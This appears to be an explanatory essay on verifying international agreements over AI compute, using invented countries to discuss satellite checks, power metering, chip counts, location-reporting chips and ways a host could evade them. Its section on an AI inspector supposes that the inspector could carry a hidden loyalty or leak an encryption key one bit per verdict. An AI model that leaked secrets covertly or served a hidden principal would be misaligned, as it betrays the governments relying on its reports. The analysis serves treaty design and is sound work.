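The easiest check is to lay the site diagram over a satellite photograph. If the diagram shows two AI halls and the photograph shows three buildings with heavy cooling, the rival can ask about the third. The host loses nothing, because the rival's satellites would have photographed the site anyway. But a photograph cannot show whether the halls are full of hardware.

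A power meter helps check the declared number of chips. Tarn Valley declares 250,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw about 200 megawatts if each used as much power as at Abilene. If the meter never rises above 60 megawatts, most of the chips are idle or somewhere else. Infrared images of the cooling equipment provide a cross-check.

Frequent power readings can expose the host's data. According to Harack and colleagues, someone who records a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can sometimes extract data from it, even when the chip encrypts its work. Readings that combine many chips over longer periods avoid this risk, though they still show how busy a company is. A compromise would be a sealed meter that stays on the site and gives inspectors only the highest reading of each month.

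Power readings are also poor evidence of what the chips are doing, and Baker and colleagues judged them too coarse to verify compliance with detailed rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require continuous checks on how declared sites use their chips. According to its commentary, power, heat and network traffic offer clues, but reasonable assurance would probably also require inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and monitoring features in the chips.

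### A visit to Tarn Valley

Managed access lets a host protect secrets during a visit, as long as the inspectors can still check what they came to check. Suppose Belmar's inspectors want to know whether Building 1 holds the declared number and type of chips. Aldria sets the route, covers screens and labels, supplies the measuring tools and keeps an escort beside each visitor. Nuclear inspectors have worked with escorts from the host country for decades.

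The inspectors count the racks and then pick chips at random from a list of serial numbers. If Tarn Valley uses the same kind of chip as Abilene, its 250,000 H100-equivalents are about 100,000 chips. If Aldria has secretly moved 2 per cent of them, a sample of 150 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that is missing, because 1 − 0.98^150 is about 0.95. Aldria must not know beforehand which chips the inspectors will pick. A missing chip is weak evidence of cheating by itself, since AI chips often fail and technicians replace them.

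Even on a well-managed visit, inspectors see doors, corridors and some of the staff, and the chips they most want to count may be in the rooms that hold the weights. The best time for a thorough inspection is therefore before the weights arrive. The IAEA checks nuclear plants during construction to make sure the builders have not added hidden rooms or pipes, and Baker and colleagues suggested doing the same at data centres. At that stage inspectors can look behind every wall without coming near any model weights. Harack and colleagues likewise expected intensive inspections at first and occasional ones later, either at random or when the host changes equipment or the rival has a specific suspicion.

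Sealed cameras can show whether anyone has moved the chips between inspectors' visits. They need to watch the loading doors and the corridors leading to them, not screens or guard posts, and inspectors can collect the recordings on their next visit. Seals and tamper-evident cases show whether someone has opened a rack or interfered with a camera. Harack and colleagues thought that most such seals would not weaken the host's security at all. Pointing a camera at a staff entrance would weaken it, because the recordings would show a rival the faces of the people who work there.

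Interviews raise the same problem in a worse form. Employees could expose a false entry by giving inconsistent answers, or report one through a confidential channel. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including builders and suppliers, so a large deception would probably involve many people. But if Belmar's officials talk privately with Aldria's engineers, Belmar's spies gain the contacts that Aldria withheld by leaving names off the declaration. Baker and colleagues mention a verification office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct the interviews. For an AI site, such an office should also keep employees' names from the government it reports to.

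### Looking for sites left off the list

Satellites can find a very large site but may miss one that uses less than about 10 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommended tracking chips more than buildings. Most data centres contain no AI chips, and some run secret government networks that no state will open to a rival. Fewer than 20 factories made the most advanced chips in 2024, so inspectors could record each new chip as it left the factory and track it through every change of owner until it is destroyed.

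The millions of chips already in use are harder to trace because nobody kept a central record of where they went. Governments would have to work out their locations from company reports, invoices and spot checks. Complete sales records would show a rival which companies are expanding, so the host could give the totals to the rival and the customers' names only to a neutral auditor.

When a building looks suspicious, the rival needs the right to visit it at short notice, which arms controllers call a challenge inspection. Short notice matters because ten thousand H100-equivalents are only about 4,000 chips of the Abilene type, and a crew could remove them within days. The cooling pipes and heavy cables would be harder to remove. If an inspector found liquid cooling and an 8-megawatt power supply in a building the host had called a furniture warehouse, the host would have to explain why they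 were there.

Tips that prompt such visits would often come from spies. Baker and colleagues noted that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. An agreement therefore doesn't end the need for espionage, nor does it solve the problem Arnold raised, that a company cannot tell a monitor from a thief. But it lets governments act on a tip without first breaking into a network.

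### A count of Aldria's chips

Suppose Belmar wants to know whether Aldria's list is complete. Aldria has declared 3.05 million H100-equivalents: 250,000 at each of twelve sites, and a national total of 50,000 at smaller sites. Belmar's analysts make their own estimate. All the figures are invented, and each margin of error contains the true value nine times out of ten.

| Item | H100-equivalents | Margin |
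|---|---|---|
| Made in Aldria | 2,400,000 | ± 120,000 |
| Recorded imports | 900,000 | ± 30,000 |
| Smuggled imports | 100,000 | ± 60,000 |
| Failed or scrapped | −150,000 | ± 50,000 |
| In places too small to report | −100,000 | ± 40,000 |
| **Expected on the declaration** | **3,150,000** | **± 152,000** |
| Declared | 3,050,000 | |
| **Gap** | **100,000** | **± 152,000** |

The combined margin is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. This rule assumes the errors are independent, so some cancel out. If every estimate were wrong in the same direction, the total error could reach 300,000.

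The true gap probably lies between −52,000 and 252,000, so Aldria may be hiding nothing or as much computing power as Tarn Valley has. A single site with that much would need about 200 megawatts and would be hard to hide from satellites. Twenty-five sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents each would need only 8 megawatts apiece and might escape notice. The two methods therefore work best together, because satellites limit the size of any one hidden site and the count limits the total.

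Belmar also has to decide how large a gap justifies a complaint. If it complains whenever the gap exceeds 152,000 H100-equivalents, it will falsely accuse an honest Aldria in about one check out of 20. If Aldria hides 100,000, it will escape detection about seven times out of ten. If it hides 250,000, it will escape about one time in seven. A lower threshold would catch more cheating but produce more false accusations.

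Better factory records would help most. If inspectors at the factories cut the production margin from 5 per cent to 1, the combined margin would fall to about 96,000, and uncertainty about smuggling would become the largest remaining error. A secret factory would make the count misleading, though its builders would need rare machines that other states can track. If Aldria's stock grows 2.5-fold in a year and the percentage errors stay the same, the combined margin will grow to 380,000.

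Actual estimates are much rougher at present, because researchers still cannot trace millions of chips to an owner.

Aldria would still face the threat of sabotage even if a second Tarn Valley went undetected, because Belmar would still know about 92 per cent of Aldria's capacity. With a 90 per cent chance of disabling each known site, the first formula for delay gives 1.9 years, compared with 2.5 if Belmar knew about every site. The hidden site would matter much more if Aldria could finish the dangerous project there without the other sites.

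### Chips that report where they are

A chip can help to show its location by answering a message quickly. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it and sends back. Signals travel through glass fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after two milliseconds, the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away by cable. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer, because nothing travels faster than light. Repeating the test from servers in different places narrows down the area.

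Cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays, so the estimated location is accurate only to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. That is enough to show that a chip declared at Tarn Valley has not gone abroad, but not to distinguish Tarn Valley from an undeclared hall 30 kilometres away, and it is far too imprecise to guide a missile. Hendrycks and colleagues recommended location features mainly to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states, a purpose for which a rough location is more useful.

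The owner could also cheat by extracting the secret key and putting it in a small device at Tarn Valley, which would then answer for a chip somewhere else. A government that owns the chips can take as long as it likes to extract the key. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security chip in 2020 with a laptop. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought AI chips with good enough protection were at least two years away. They expected a tamper-proof case with its own processor, fitted to existing chips, to take one or two years to develop and another year to make and install.

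Location reports also need a network connection, which conflicts with the air gap in the draft SL5 standard. A chip that stops responding may have moved, broken or lost its connection, so inspectors would have to check a sample of these chips.

### An AI inspector that gives only a verdict

The AI inspector that Hendrycks and his co-authors suggested would give the rival only a verdict. An AI can adapt its questions to what it finds, as a human expert would, and its owners can wipe its memory afterwards. For a vulnerability agreement, it might report whether Building 3 runs only ordinary cloud services. If so, the rival can leave the building alone without learning whose services they are.

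The inspector would run on a protected computer that both governments have examined. A technique called confidential computing keeps data encrypted except inside a sealed part of the chip, and certifies which program ran there. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted it with the AI developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to test a model without exposing it. Harack and colleagues proposed doing the most sensitive checks in a neutral data centre that the rivals would build and guard together.

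The host has to trust that the inspector will not smuggle anything out. Each yes-or-no verdict carries one bit of information, and a two-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits, so nobody could steal the weights this way. But an encryption key may be only 256 bits long, and a dishonest inspector that gave one verdict a day could leak one in less than nine months. The host therefore needs to read the inspector's code and limit the number of questions.

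The rival has to trust that the host has not deceived the inspector. Aldria might show the inspector a harmless copy of the code, or tamper with the computer the inspector runs on. Harack and colleagues pointed out that nobody can fully examine an advanced chip without destroying it, or prove that two chips are identical. Whoever trained the inspector could have given it a hidden loyalty. Both sides could test it beforehand, but the rival would want to keep some tests secret so that the host could not prepare for them. The host would then worry about what the secret tests were looking for. AI systems have become much better at technical work since these proposals appeared, so mutual trust now looks like a larger obstacle than the inspector's technical ability.

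A verdict given without its evidence would also be a poor reason to attack. Suppose the inspector wrongly reports a breach 1 per cent of the time. Monthly checks at twelve sites would produce about 1.4 false accusations a year, and neither government could see the evidence behind them. An adverse verdict should lead to a closer inspection by people, and sabotage should be considered only much later.

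### Claims that nobody can check

No inspection can prove that the weights exist in only one place, because someone may have copied them months ago. Scher and Thiergart suggested confining a model to a few closely monitored data centres from the start of training, and warned that this might be the only chance to keep track of it. Even then, an inspector who watched all the data leaving a building could not be sure what it contained, because the sender could disguise part of a model as ordinary traffic.

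A visit also cannot show that a site's workload has stayed the same since. A two-terabyte model crosses a 100-gigabit-per-second link in under three minutes, so Project C could be moved out of Building 1 within minutes of the inspectors leaving. Continuous network monitoring might reveal the move, but the devices for it are still at the research stage. The chip count stays valid for longer, because moving 100,000 chips takes many trucks and a lot of labour.

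These limits matter less if a rival mainly wants to know where the computing power is, but a great deal if the agreement promises that a particular model will not be moved. Drafters should leave such a promise out because neither side could tell whether the other was keeping it.

### Decoys, late updates and refused visits

A decoy site can help a country hide real chips as well as draw attacks away from them. Suppose Aldria builds an empty hall with cooling fans and declares 250,000 H100-equivalents there, while keeping the real chips in unlisted buildings. The national count would still balance. Electric heaters could make the hall's power use and roof temperature look convincing, so Belmar would have to send someone inside to look at the racks.

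Builders also use heaters innocently, to test the cooling before the chips arrive. An honest host would declare the test and its end date, and could later show inspectors the chips. If Aldria said that a delivery was late, Belmar could ask for the order and the serial numbers, and check whether those chips arrived when Aldria said they would.

Late reporting can look like cheating. If a country's compute grows 2.5-fold a year and its companies report new chips a month late, its list will always omit about 7 per cent of the chips it has. For Aldria that is roughly 240,000 H100-equivalents, almost as many as at Tarn Valley. Asking for a new total a month later would not show whether the gap came from delay or cheating, because more unreported chips would have arrived by then. Belmar should instead pick particular shipments and check whether they appear on the next list.

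The pattern of mistakes can also help show whether they were deliberate. Careless clerks sometimes list too many chips and sometimes too few, and they make mistakes at unimportant sites as well as important ones. If the errors always hide capacity, and always at sites that one developer uses, carelessness is a less likely explanation. Reporting an error before anyone asks also counts in a host's favour. Baker and colleagues applied similar reasoning to companies that break the rules. A government would normally notice a violation on its own territory before foreigners did, so one that reports the company is probably not an accomplice, while one that stays silent may be.

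Refusing a visit is the most ambiguous act, because the host may be concealing chips or protecting an unrelated secret next door, as Iraq was in the 1990s. Baker and colleagues observed that an agreement can make refusal itself a breach, so that the rival doesn't have to prove what was inside. The agreement should still offer an honest host alternatives, such as a different route, a covered room or a visit the next morning. In the meantime, inspectors could watch the exits to make sure no chips leave. A host that turned down every alternative would be hard to believe.

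Belmar should respond to an unexplained gap or refusal with gradually stronger measures. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification, then opening a focused investigation, and then carrying out more intrusive checks at the site. After that, Belmar could demand a temporary shutdown of the cluster or impose a limited penalty. Each step gives an honest government another chance to produce the missing chips.
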